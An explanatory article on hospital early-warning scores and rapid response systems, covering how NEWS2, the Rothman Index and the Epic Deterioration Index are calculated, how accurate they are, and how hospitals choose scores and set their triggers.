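# Early-Warning Scores and Deterioration Indices as Triggers for Rapid Response in Hospitals

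## How hospitals detect and respond to a patient who is getting worse

A rapid response system is how a hospital finds patients on its general wards who are getting worse and brings them skilled help before they have a cardiac arrest or die. Ward staff measure each patient's vital signs (breathing rate, blood oxygen, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and alertness) at regular intervals. In many hospitals they convert the measurements into an early-warning score, a number that rises as the vital signs move away from normal. A rule sets the trigger, the score or single vital-sign value at which somebody must respond. A track-and-trigger system combines regular observations with such a rule. Escalation means calling someone more senior or more specialised, or moving the patient to a higher level of care.

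Hospitals built these systems because ward patients usually show warning signs before they collapse. In studies from 1990 to 2002 summarized by Hillman, Chen and Jones (2014) in *Rapid response systems*, more than 80% of patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital had documented deterioration in their vital signs during the eight hours before it. About 70% of those who went from a general ward to intensive care had shown abnormal signs for at least eight hours. The problem was often how hospitals responded to these signs. According to Hillman (2008), in *Rapid response systems*, nurses recorded the worsening signs, but hospitals had neither trained them nor given them the authority to act. Hospitals relied on junior doctors, who also had little training in resuscitation and who passed problems up through the ranks, which could take hours or days.

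### From the observation round to the response team

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman is in an English hospital two days after a bowel operation. The hospital uses NEWS2, the current version of the UK's National Early Warning Score. At 2 p.m. her score is 2. Under the response table in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a score from 1 to 4 means a registered nurse should assess her and staff should repeat her observations at least every four to six hours.

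At six o'clock a healthcare assistant, a support worker who is not a registered nurse, measures the patient's vital signs. The patient is breathing 22 times a minute. Her pulse is 104, her systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) is 106 and her oxygen saturation is 95%. She is awake, makes sense and has no fever. Each of the first four readings adds one or two points to her early-warning score, although none looks dramatic. The total is 5, the threshold for an urgent review.

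The healthcare assistant tells the patient's registered nurse, who checks on the patient and contacts the ward doctor. The nurse will usually also tell the nurse in charge, who runs the shift and can free a colleague to take the observations, which are now due every hour. *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score* (Holland and Kellett, 2023) points out that a raised score does not show what is wrong or what to do about it, so the doctor must examine the patient and check which measurements raised the score, and why. After a bowel operation, the cause might be bleeding, infection or only pain. The doctor orders blood tests and fluids and decides whether to involve critical care now or wait.

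By seven o'clock her breathing rate is 24, her pulse is 112 and her systolic pressure is 99, bringing her score to 7. Under the rule, she now needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, including somebody who can manage an airway. The nurse must immediately inform a specialist registrar (a senior trainee) or a more senior doctor on the patient's own medical team. Staff should monitor her vital signs continuously and consider moving her to a high-dependency or intensive care bed.

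The response team that comes to the patient is usually a critical care outreach team in the UK, a rapid response team in the United States and a medical emergency team in Australia. These teams differ partly in staffing. *A physician-led medical emergency team increases the rate of medical interventions* describes the American and British teams as often led by nurses and the Australian teams as often led by doctors. At the bedside, a team may prescribe treatment, secure the airway, put a line into a central vein and begin intensive care before a bed in the intensive care unit is free. It may also have to find out whether the patient has a ceiling of care, an agreed limit on treatment such as no transfer to intensive care. If nobody has discussed one, a senior doctor may need to decide how much further treatment is appropriate.

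The research literature divides this process into an "afferent limb" and an "efferent limb", terms taken from the nerves that carry signals towards the brain and away from it. The afferent limb runs from the observations, through the score and the trigger, to the person who calls for help. The efferent limb is the team that responds and what it does. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* traces the scheme to 2006 and lists two supporting parts, one for administration and one for reviewing how the system performs. The Royal College of Physicians uses a plainer scheme, a chain of recorder, recogniser and responder. In the example, the recorder is the healthcare assistant, the recogniser is the registered nurse, and the responders are the doctor and the outreach team.

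The process can fail at any step. An accurate score does not help a patient if the assistant does not report it, or if the doctor is in the operating theatre. The College therefore wants the teams who answer scores of 5 or more to be available day and night, and to put that duty before their others. Holland and Kellett note that the system of assigning more senior staff to higher scores came from expert opinion and took no account of workload. They also ask what evidence there is that explaining a mild disturbance takes less clinical skill than explaining a severe one.

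### Single calling criteria and added scores

The first of these systems did not use a score. In 1989, 71% of cardiac arrests on the general wards of Liverpool Hospital, in Sydney, were fatal, according to *Do nurses know when to summon emergency assistance?* (Daffurn, Lee and colleagues, 1994). Ken Hillman, an intensive care physician, and his colleagues replaced the hospital's cardiac arrest team with a medical emergency team that staff could call before a patient's heart stopped. Liverpool Hospital's *Medical Emergency Team* page dates the change to 1990, but Hillman's 2008 account dates it to 1989.

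Staff called the team on single-parameter criteria, meaning that one sufficiently abnormal finding was enough. Bristow, Hillman and colleagues (2000), in *Rates of in-hospital arrests, deaths and intensive care admissions*, print the list:

- a breathing rate of 5 or less, or 36 or more
- a pulse of 40 or less, or 140 or more
- a systolic pressure of 90 or less
- a threatened airway, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest
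- repeated or prolonged seizures
- a fall of more than two points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness
- concern about the patient for any reason not on the list

The last item is a worry criterion, which lets staff call because they are concerned, whatever the patient's measurements. Any member of staff could make the call, and it brought an intensive care registrar, a senior intensive care nurse and a medical registrar straight to the bedside, bypassing the usual order of seniority.

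Morgan, Williams and Wright presented the first early-warning score in 1997 at the James Paget Hospital in Norfolk, England. They gave each vital sign points based on how far it was from normal, then added the points. Holland and Kellett stress that the score was meant only to get skilled help to the bedside of patients who showed signs of present or approaching critical illness, not to forecast what would happen to them.

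Adding up scores for several vital signs can identify patients whom single criteria miss. At seven o'clock, the invented patient had a NEWS2 score of 7 and an outreach team on its way, but she would have met none of Liverpool's vital-sign criteria because her breathing, pulse and blood pressure were only moderately abnormal. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient can reach a score of 12 without a single extreme value. Single criteria can also trigger too easily, since pain or anxiety can cause a racing heart. The College cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions that compared the original NEWS with 44 sets of single-parameter criteria. NEWS discriminated well across a range of outcomes, while the single-parameter criteria produced high trigger rates.

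Australian hospitals have usually kept to single criteria, and Hillman and colleagues defend the choice. They argue that adding up points introduces complexity and inaccuracy, may draw clinicians' attention from the patient to the numbers, and leaves out staff concern as a reason to call. The last objection does not hold against NEWS2, because the College's rules let clinicians escalate care whenever they think it necessary, whatever the score. The objection about errors is fair for paper charts but much weaker where a computer does the sum. The evidence on prediction favours the added score, but single criteria are easier to remember, which matters in a system that relies on staff to call for help.

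By the 2000s British hospitals were using many different scores, often with local alterations, so the same number could mean different things in different hospitals. The Royal College of Physicians issued one national score, NEWS, in 2012. It slightly modified an earlier score that researchers had derived from 198,755 sets of observations on 35,585 patients. The 2017 revision, NEWS2, added a separate oxygen scale for patients whose lung disease causes carbon dioxide to build up in the blood, and it gave new confusion 3 points, the most that any one sign can score. The 2012 rules had treated a 3 on any one sign as the same level of alert as a total of 5. New analysis indicated that escalating on a single 3 would add 40% to the workload and find only 3% more of the bad outcomes, so under NEWS2 a single 3 still calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor but is a lower level of alert than a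 total of 5. NHS England made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, but Holland and Kellett report that only 64.5% of UK hospitals had adopted it by 2021.

Electronic records then made possible the deterioration index, a risk score that software computes automatically from many items in the record. Two prominent examples are the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Because the software can also send alerts automatically, a warning no longer depends on a person to pass it on, but no one judges whether it is needed before it goes out. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, warn that when software ties a threshold directly to a recommended response, alerts can reach high rates with no human judgement to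 moderate them.

### How accurate a score is

Four measures of accuracy recur in research on these scores, and the same Birmingham study supplies the numbers to illustrate them. Pankhurst and colleagues took the first NEWS2 score of each patient's day at the Queen Elizabeth Hospital between November 2018 and July 2019. They then checked whether the patient died or had an unplanned admission to intensive care within the next 24 hours. They left out patients for whom doctors had decided against attempting resuscitation, and the first day of planned admissions. With the trigger at 5, the scores divide like this:

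| First score of the day | Died or entered intensive care within 24 hours | Did neither | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 or more | 268 | 13,525 | 13,793 |
| Below 5 | 312 | 244,573 | 244,885 |
| Total | 580 | 258,098 | 258,678 |

The trigger caught 268 of the 580 bad outcomes, a sensitivity of 46%. The score stayed below the trigger on 244,573 of 258,098 uneventful days, a specificity of 95%. A bad outcome followed 268 of the 13,793 triggers, a positive predictive value of 1.9%. Staff would therefore have to assess about 52 patients to find one who was about to die or enter intensive care.

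The trigger has a specificity of 95% but a positive predictive value of only 2% because the outcome is rare, following roughly one score in 450. The trigger is wrong on only 5% of uneventful days, but there are so many of these days that it produces more than 13,000 false alarms, against 268 true ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients who get worse. At a threshold of 7, the positive predictive value doubles to 4% and sensitivity falls to 26%.

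The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen score that preceded a bad outcome is higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on which score is chosen as the trigger. In Birmingham, the same scoring system had an AUROC of 0.78 when researchers counted only the first score of the day and 0.85 when they counted every score. Patients had an average of nine sets of observations in the 24 hours before a bad outcome, so counting every score gives extra weight to people whom staff probably already knew to be ill. Published AUROCs are therefore hard to compare unless the studies counted scores in the same way.

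The term "false alarm" can also be misleading, because it can include patients who were helped by the call. If fluids and antibiotics settle the woman with the bowel operation and she stays on the ward, she counts as a false alarm in the table, though the call may have saved her life. Holland and Kellett compare NEWS to a fire alarm, which should be judged by the fires it helps to prevent or put out, not by how many buildings it correctly predicted would burn down. This problem probably distorts the Birmingham figures less than usual, because the hospital's alerts still ran on an older score while staff recorded NEWS2 alongside it. But staff were also calling for help based on the older score, so some of those 13,525 triggers may well belong to patients whom treatment rescued.

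### Following, overriding or not attending to a trigger

A clinician can do one of three things with a trigger. The first is to follow it and call whomever the rule names.

The second is to override it, which means deliberately departing from what the score requires. A nurse may call the outreach team about a patient who scores 1 but looks very ill, or a doctor may leave a patient with a score of 6 where she is because the cause is known and already being treated. The Royal College of Physicians allows for both. Concern is always enough to justify escalating, but a clinician who thinks a patient is in less danger than the score suggests should take that judgement to someone more senior, and staff should record the reasons for not acting in the notes.

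The third is not to consider the trigger at all, because nobody saw it, because a busy nurse saw it and forgot, or because alerts so rarely lead to anything that staff have stopped reading them closely. The last of these is called alert fatigue, and it is understandable. In the Birmingham data, someone who assumed that every score of 5 or more was a false alarm would have been right 98% of the time.

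When a trigger is not followed by a call, the patient's chart does not show whether staff decided against calling or failed to notice the trigger, unless someone recorded a reason. At Liverpool in the second half of 1996, when calling was still optional, staff called the emergency team 150 times, although Bristow and colleagues had expected as many as 706 calls based on earlier research. The totals do not show how much of the shortfall came from decisions not to call and how much from unnoticed triggers.

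## How NEWS2, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are calculated

Anyone with a printed chart can calculate a NEWS2 score. Software calculates the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, and nobody on the ward can repeat the calculation, although the Rothman Index's inventors have published much more of their method than Epic has. A nurse who disagrees with a score can argue the point better if she or he can see how it was calculated. All three scores depend in part on judgements that staff have already made about the patient.

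### NEWS2

NEWS2 adds up the points for seven inputs: six vital signs, and whether the patient is breathing extra oxygen.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, or 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | | Oxygen | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, or 220 or more |
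| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, or 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The highest possible NEWS2 total is 20. The saturation row does not apply to patients scored on the separate oxygen scale. The Royal College of Physicians tells hospitals not to use NEWS2 for children under 16 or pregnant patients, because their bodies can respond differently to illness. It also advises caution after a spinal cord injury, which can disturb the nerves that regulate pulse, blood pressure and temperature.

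The working group that designed the original NEWS chose these six vital signs because hospitals already measured them routinely. It based the points on an analysis of patient records, the ranges used in other scores and its members' clinical opinion. High blood pressure scores nothing until it reaches 220, because in acute illness a low or falling pressure is usually more worrying. Extra oxygen adds 2 points because patients who need it are at greater risk. The group considered adding points for age but was not convinced that the evidence justified them. It left out urine output because most patients do not need it measured, and pain because pain or its cause usually disturbs the vital signs anyway.

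The total then determines how often staff repeat the observations and who must come. The Royal College of Physicians sets out five levels:

| NEWS2 result | Repeat observations | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Staff continue routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
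| 3 in a single parameter | At least every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team; a clinician, usually a ward doctor, reviews the patient urgently and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | At least every hour | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and requests an urgent assessment by a clinician or team competent in acute illness, who decides whether to involve critical care |
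| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | The nurse immediately informs a specialist registrar or more senior doctor; a team with critical care and advanced airway skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer to high-dependency or intensive care |

Suppose a man on a medical ward is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points). His oxygen saturation is 94% on air (1), his systolic pressure is 108 (1), his pulse is 95 (1) and his temperature is 38.4 °C (1). He is alert (0). His total is 6, so he needs an urgent review and hourly observations. The fever suggests an infection, and the College wants staff to consider sepsis whenever a patient who may have an infection scores 5 or more. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

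A small change in one reading can alter the response. If the man were breathing 20 times a minute instead of 22, his total would be 4, and the rule would require only a nurse's assessment.

Treatment changes the total too. If staff give him oxygen and his saturation rises to 97%, he loses the point for low saturation but gains 2 for the oxygen. His total rises to 7, which requires an emergency assessment, although there is more oxygen in his blood than before. This is deliberate, because a patient who needs extra oxygen to reach 97% is sicker than one who reaches it on air. If paracetamol brings his temperature down to 37.9 °C, he loses a point, whether or not anyone has treated the infection.

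### The Rothman Index

The inventors of the Rothman Index wanted to derive its weights from death rates rather than expert opinion. Rothman, Rothman and Solinger (2013) set out the method in *Placing clinical variables on a common linear scale of empirically based risk*, using 42,302 admissions to Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida. They matched the hospital's records to the US government's file of deaths. The index is named after Florence A. Rothman, whose death inspired the work.

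For the pulse, the researchers took each patient's last reading before discharge and calculated, for every heart rate, what share of patients died within a year. They used a moving average to smooth out chance differences between neighbouring heart rates. Then they found the lowest death rate on the curve and subtracted it from all the others:

*Excess risk at a given value = one-year death rate at that value − lowest one-year death rate at any value*

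This produced a U-shaped curve, with excess risk below 4% for heart rates from 47 to 74 and higher on either side. The curve shows differences in risk that a hand-calculated score can miss. The Modified Early Warning Score, an older points-based system, gives no points for any heart rate between 50 and 100, but Rothman and colleagues found a mortality risk of more than 15% near the top of that range. They also produced a curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. Risk was lowest from 0.5 to 1.3 mg/dl, close to the hospital laboratory's normal range.

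The Rothman Index is meant to detect patients who are currently getting worse, but it is based on deaths over the following year because too few patients die in hospital to give a reliable death rate for every value of every measurement. As a check, the researchers drew a second set of curves from patients' first readings after admission and deaths during the hospital stay. The two sets had similar shapes, with correlations of 0.92 for both heart rate and creatinine, where 1 would be a perfect match.

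Death within a year depends heavily on long-standing illness and frailty, so a patient can have a poor Rothman Index for weeks without getting any worse. A sudden change is therefore probably better evidence of deterioration than a poor value alone. The index's makers intended clinicians to follow it as a line graph for each patient. *Beyond Reporting Early Warning Score Sensitivity* (Winter, Kubis and Bonafide, 2019) reports that the children's version issues a standard alert when the index falls by at least 30% in 24 hours or 40% in six hours, and whenever it is 30 or lower.

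#### Why nurses' assessments count

Once a shift, nurses in many American hospitals examine each patient from head to toe and record whether each body system meets a written standard. To pass the food assessment, a patient must chew and swallow without difficulty and eat more than half of the diet ordered. To pass the neurological assessment, the patient must be alert, speak coherently, and know who and where they are, what time it is and what is happening. The excess risk for failing an assessment is the death rate among patients who failed it minus the rate among those who passed.

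The inventors included these assessments because they were already in the electronic record and because failing them was strongly associated with death. *Measuring the modified early warning score and the Rothman Index* (2014) tested the index on 32,472 patient visits to Abington Memorial Hospital in Pennsylvania. Patients were failing the food assessment in 81% of the observations from the last 24 hours of life, compared with 28% of all other observations. For the neurological assessment, the figures were 91% and 39%. The average temperature was the same in both groups, though very high and very low temperatures can cancel out in an average. Two of the study's authors were employees and shareholders of PeraHealth, which then sold products based on the index.

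The version in that study has 26 inputs:

- six vital-sign measurements: breathing rate, pulse, temperature, oxygen saturation, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure
- seven blood results: creatinine, urea nitrogen, sodium, potassium, chloride, haemoglobin and white cell count
- 11 head-to-toe assessments, covering the heart, breathing, the nervous system, food, digestion, urination, movement, circulation in the limbs, skin, mental and social state, and safety
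- the heart rhythm
- the Braden Scale, a nurse's rating of the risk of pressure sores

The 2013 paper also used a pain assessment, which is not on this list. Vital signs contribute 35% of the index, nursing assessments 34% and blood tests 31%. The software recalculates the index whenever someone enters a new observation. Blood results count in full for 24 hours, at half weight for the next 24, and then not at all, so the index can change even if nobody has measured anything new.

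#### Adding the risks, and why a low score is bad

The method expresses every input as a percentage risk of death, so the software can add them together. In the 2013 paper, Rothman and colleagues tried a simple sum of the risks for heart rate, creatinine and 12 nursing assessments. The sum averaged 7.5 among patients who went home, 24.2 among those who went to a skilled nursing facility and 42.4 among those who died.

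A lower Rothman Index means higher risk. A score of 100 means that no input deviates from its minimum-risk value, according to *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care*. The software subtracts from 100 as the risks in that sum accumulate, down to a minimum of −91, according to Fitzpatrick, Guck and Van de Louw (2018), in *Impact of Rothman index on delay of ICU transfer*. Staff who move from a hospital that uses NEWS2, where higher scores mean higher risk, therefore have to get used to treating low scores as the warning sign.

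Adding the risks works best if each input measures something different. Rothman and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between their inputs and concluded that there was little double counting. But the correlation between failing the neurological assessment and failing the safety assessment was 0.5, so a confused patient who might fall could lose points twice for one problem. Rothman and colleagues acknowledge that they did no multivariate analysis, which would have estimated the risk attached to each input while holding the others constant.

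### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic's index weights its inputs using regression, a statistical method that estimates all the weights together from past patients' records. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023), a study of the index in eight Midwestern hospitals, gives the fullest independent description. Epic released the index in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning higher risk. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Epic Deterioration Index*, counts 31 inputs, including vital signs, blood results, nursing assessments and demographic details.

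The model is an ordinal logistic regression, which suits outcomes that come in order of severity. Epic trained it to predict two:

- escalation within 12 hours, meaning a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team or the cardiac arrest team
- death within 38 hours, taking the time of discharge as the time of death

In the usual form of such a model, the software multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a total, S. It then converts S into the probability of an outcome at least as bad as a given level:

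*Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(c − S))*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *c* is a cut-off, which is higher for death than for escalation. Epic's values are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the cut-off is 3 for escalation or death and 5 for death alone. A patient with an S of 0 has a 4.7% chance of escalation or death and a 0.7% chance of death alone. If new readings raise S to 1, the chances become 11.9% and 1.8%. The formula uses the same weights for both outcomes, so anything that raises the predicted risk of escalation also raises the predicted risk of death.

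The Epic Deterioration Index is safer to use for ranking patients than as a percentage chance of deterioration, because Byrd and colleagues found that it consistently overstated the risk. When the score was 68.3 or higher, only about 10% of predictions were followed within 12 hours by mechanical ventilation, a move to intensive care or death. The comparison is not exact, because their definition of deterioration left out calls to the response team, which Epic's includes.

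The software recalculates the index every 15 minutes. In the Midwestern study, it produced more than five million scores, or about 350 per hospital stay. Most of those calculations probably used little new information. If staff take a patient's vital signs every four hours, 16 successive scores may use the same set.

#### What Epic has disclosed

Epic has disclosed the type of model and the outcomes it predicts, and Byrd and colleagues list the inputs in a supplement to their paper. They also report that Epic excluded labour and delivery patients from the training data. Epic has not released detailed demographic information about the patients in that data, and it does not report how well the index works by race, ethnicity, age or sex. The weights are proprietary, so an outside researcher can run the index on a hospital's patients and count its errors but cannot rebuild it from the published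 description.

Epic has released some accuracy results of its own, from three sites according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In late 2022 it began measuring accuracy using every score instead of each patient's highest score, because it considered this closer to what clinicians experience. Byrd and colleagues, who published Epic's newer figure with the company's permission, describe this as a change in evaluation method and do not mention a new model.

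Epic does not appear to have announced a revised model in 2025 or 2026. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on 11 hospitals that used the index under the same name and with the same 15-minute cycle. Raths, in *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*, reports that researchers there are now looking at patients whose scores are rising rapidly. This would be a new use of the score and would not require Epic to change the model. However, if Epic changed only the weights, people outside the company and its customers would be unlikely to notice.

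### What a nurse can reconstruct at the bedside

| | NEWS2 | Rothman Index | Epic Deterioration Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 to 20 | 100 down to −91 | 0 to 100 |
| Direction of danger | Up | Down | Up |
| Number of inputs | 7 | 26 | 31 |
| Source of the weights | Patient records, earlier scores and clinical opinion | Death rates, mainly in the year after discharge | Regression on past patients' records |
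| When the score changes | When staff take observations | When new data reach the record, or blood results age | Every 15 minutes, if the inputs have changed |
| Can a nurse recalculate it? | Yes | No, though parts of the method are public | No |

The nurse looking after the man with a score of 6 can tell the doctor that 2 points come from his breathing and 1 each from four mild abnormalities. If the breathing rate looks wrong, the nurse can count again and correct the total within a couple of minutes. The doctor can see that the fever accounts for only 1 point, so paracetamol alone would not bring the score below the threshold of 5.

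Nurses enter many of the Rothman Index's inputs themselves and may guess which one lowered the score, but they cannot work out by how much. The 2013 paper includes risk curves for heart rate and creatinine, and the makers say that qualified researchers can use the index free of charge, but neither is much help during a shift. EMCrit, a critical care blog, describes the algorithm as proprietary. Winter and colleagues used a tool that PeraHealth supplied to find out which inputs had caused an alert. The index is now a regulated commercial product, and Spacelabs Healthcare's *The Rothman Index can make a vital impact in critical situations* advertises it as cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

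Nurses can look up the vital signs and blood results behind an Epic score, but they cannot calculate the score themselves without the weights. At Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, staff see the score as a colour-coded number on the patient's summary report and can add it to their patient lists. A nurse who thinks the score is too high can check whether a reading is wrong, but cannot calculate how much that reading changed the score, so any disagreement has to rest on an examination of the patient.

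A doctor who overrides a NEWS2 score of 6 and keeps the patient on the ward can write down which points have a harmless explanation. With an Epic score of 60, the doctor can explain why the patient seems stable but cannot show how much of the score that explanation accounts for.

### Earlier human judgement in the scores

Some inputs exist only because a clinician was already concerned enough to act. The clearest example in NEWS2 is oxygen, which adds 2 points after someone has decided that the patient needs it. Blood results enter the Rothman and Epic indices only if someone has ordered the test. Almost every patient has routine observations, but a worried nurse may take an extra set before the next one is due, which can change all three scores sooner.

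Other inputs are routine but depend on staff judgment. For NEWS2, staff must decide whether a patient's confusion is new, and the College tells them to assume that it is until they learn otherwise. The Rothman assessments require more interpretation. To pass the assessment of mental and social state, a patient must behave appropriately to the situation and have an "adequate support system", and two careful nurses could easily disagree about either.

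Winter and colleagues used 2013 records from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which did not have the Rothman Index at the time, to calculate when the children's version would have issued alerts before emergency transfers to intensive care. They studied transfers in which the child soon needed breathing support or drugs to maintain blood pressure. In 39 cases, there would have been an alert in the 24 hours before the transfer. In 35 of the 39, staff had already written a note about the child's worsening condition or its treatment, or ordered more treatment or tests.

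The orders that counted as signs of concern included new blood tests, and blood results are inputs to the index, so a doctor's worry may sometimes have led to the result that lowered the score, although the study did not test this. The study took place in a specialist hospital with experienced staff, and the authors suggest that an alert could add more in a community hospital that treats few very ill children. They also think a poor score might help an already worried nurse persuade someone more senior.

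Among the inputs that set off alerts, all the vital signs and blood results were related to the cause of the child's deterioration, but only 51% of the nursing assessments were. Some changes in the nursing assessments came from record-keeping rather than from a change in the child's condition. For example, if a nurse newly recorded an old scar as an abnormal skin finding, the child's index got worse.

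Judgement also affects what Epic's model learned to predict, because a patient is transferred to intensive care or seen by the response team only when someone decides to do so. A patient who became seriously ill on the ward but recovered without being escalated would count in the training data as not having deteriorated. The weights must therefore partly reflect which patients clinicians at the training hospitals escalated, as well as which patients were sickest. Another American model, CONCERN, deliberately uses information about clinicians' judgement by making predictions from patterns in nurses' record-keeping.

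A score that depends on staff entries cannot be calculated until staff have recorded enough data. In Philadelphia, four children deteriorated within six hours of admission, before their records contained enough data to calculate a Rothman Index.

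## Choosing a score and setting the trigger

A hospital has to choose a score and the value at which someone is called to the bedside. English acute hospitals have little say in either, because NHS England requires NEWS2 and the Royal College of Physicians set its thresholds at 5 and 7. According to Williams (2024), one advantage is that the health service can train all its staff to a single standard. American hospitals make both choices themselves and consider other factors besides accuracy.

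### Choosing the score

Houston Methodist replaced the Rothman Index with the Epic Deterioration Index one October, apparently in 2021. Its announcement, *Epic Deterioration Index Replacing Rothman for Early Detection of At-Risk Patients*, says the hospital system switched because its own evaluation had found the two indices "statistically equivalent" and because Epic's scores were clear and easy to understand. The announcement includes no accuracy figures. A claim of equivalence is convincing only if the evaluators decided beforehand how large a difference would matter and then studied enough patients to rule out one that large. If the scores are equally accurate, ease of use is a fair way to choose between them, since staff have to read the number correctly, including on night shifts.

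Yale New Haven Health, in Connecticut, faced a similar choice. According to the Yale Daily News, its hospitals had long used the Rothman Index, but staff responded inconsistently to the alerts, and Epic was offering its own index at no extra cost. Yale compared the scores before deciding. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues tested six scores on the same 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals between 2019 and 2023 (*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In 16,693 of these admissions (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

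eCART, one of the six, combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Unlike the other five, it uses trends, such as the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours.

To compare scores with different scales, the researchers matched each one to the original NEWS. Each score's lower trigger is the value whose sensitivity is closest to that of a NEWS of 5, and its higher trigger is the value whose specificity is closest to that of a NEWS of 7. "Caught" means the score reached the trigger at some time before the patient deteriorated.

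| Score | AUROC | Lower trigger | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Deteriorations caught | Higher trigger | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| eCART | 0.895 | 94 | 203 | 84% | 97 | 129 | 76% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 6 | 295 | 82% | 8 | 139 | 65% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 5 | 318 | 84% | 7 | 142 | 67% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 41 | 210 | 71% | 24 | 80 | 47% |
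| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 41 | 335 | 82% | 54 | 105 | 54% |
| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.757 | 3 | 363 | 83% | 4 | 167 | 65% |

The Rothman and Epic indices differ by only 0.02 in AUROC, so Houston's claim looks roughly right on that measure alone. At the lower trigger, however, Epic's index would have flagged 335 of every 1,000 patients and the Rothman Index 210. Epic's would have caught more of the deteriorations, but a response team that switched to it from the Rothman Index would have had 60% more patients to see.

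NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, had a higher AUROC than Epic's index. At the lower trigger, NEWS flagged slightly fewer patients and caught slightly more deteriorations. Two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, appeared to show the opposite. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the response team as deteriorations, and Edelson and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its result, since clinicians who could see Epic's score may have called because of it.

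eCART did best, flagging about 115 fewer patients per 1,000 than NEWS at the lower trigger for almost the same number of catches. Yale had already adopted it in all seven hospitals in January 2024, on the strength of these findings, according to Yale New Haven Health (2024). Edelson has equity in AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, and both Edelson and Churpek have a patent on the score that pays royalties. That is a reason for some caution about eCART's lead, and about the poor result for Epic, which competes with it. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison to settle the matter.

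The study's median warning times depend partly on how many deteriorations each score missed, because the researchers counted every miss as zero hours' warning. At the higher triggers, the median was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for Epic's index and 0 for the Rothman Index, which missed more than half of the deteriorations. Epic's index gave at least 39 hours' warning for a quarter of all deteriorations, or nearly half of those it caught, so its low median reflects misses more than late warnings.

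### How one index can have two accuracies

The Minnesota team led by Byrd ran Epic's index in eight hospitals for five months in 2021 without showing clinicians the scores. They found an AUROC of 0.759, which they called acceptable, when they counted every score, and 0.685, which they called poor, when they counted only the highest score of each hospital stay.

The first figure is based on each score and whether the patient deteriorated within the next 12 hours. The second is based on only each patient's highest score and whether the patient deteriorated at any time afterwards.

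Suppose Ann is in hospital for 25 hours and never deteriorates. Her index is calculated 100 times and is 20 every time except once, when a brief fever raises it to 60. Bob's index stays at 50 for 12 hours, and then he goes to intensive care. If researchers count every score, Bob's scores are higher than Ann's in 99% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. If they count only each patient's highest score, the index wrongly ranks Ann above Bob, and the AUROC is zero.

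Counting only each patient's highest score can make an index look more accurate. A patient who deteriorates needs only one high score at any earlier time to rank above the others, even if the scores just before the event were unremarkable. Epic's own average AUROC was 0.801 using the highest scores and 0.710 using every score. A study of Michigan hospitals also found higher accuracy per patient than per score. Researchers at Yale instead drew one score at random from each admission and repeated the draw 100 times. Because the methods differ, the index's AUROC of 0.808 at Yale is not evidence that it works better in Connecticut than in Minnesota.

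For choosing a trigger, the per-patient result is usually closer to what a response team experiences, because the team has to deal with an alert even if the score falls again 15 minutes later. The per-score result matters more to a nurse using the current score to decide what to do next.

#### Results for different groups of patients

Byrd and colleagues also checked whether the index worked equally well for different groups. At a single trigger of 63.9, its sensitivity for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was 0.64 times its sensitivity for White patients. For Black patients the ratio was 1.21. For patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity, sensitivity was 0.76 times that for patients who reported a non-Hispanic ethnicity.

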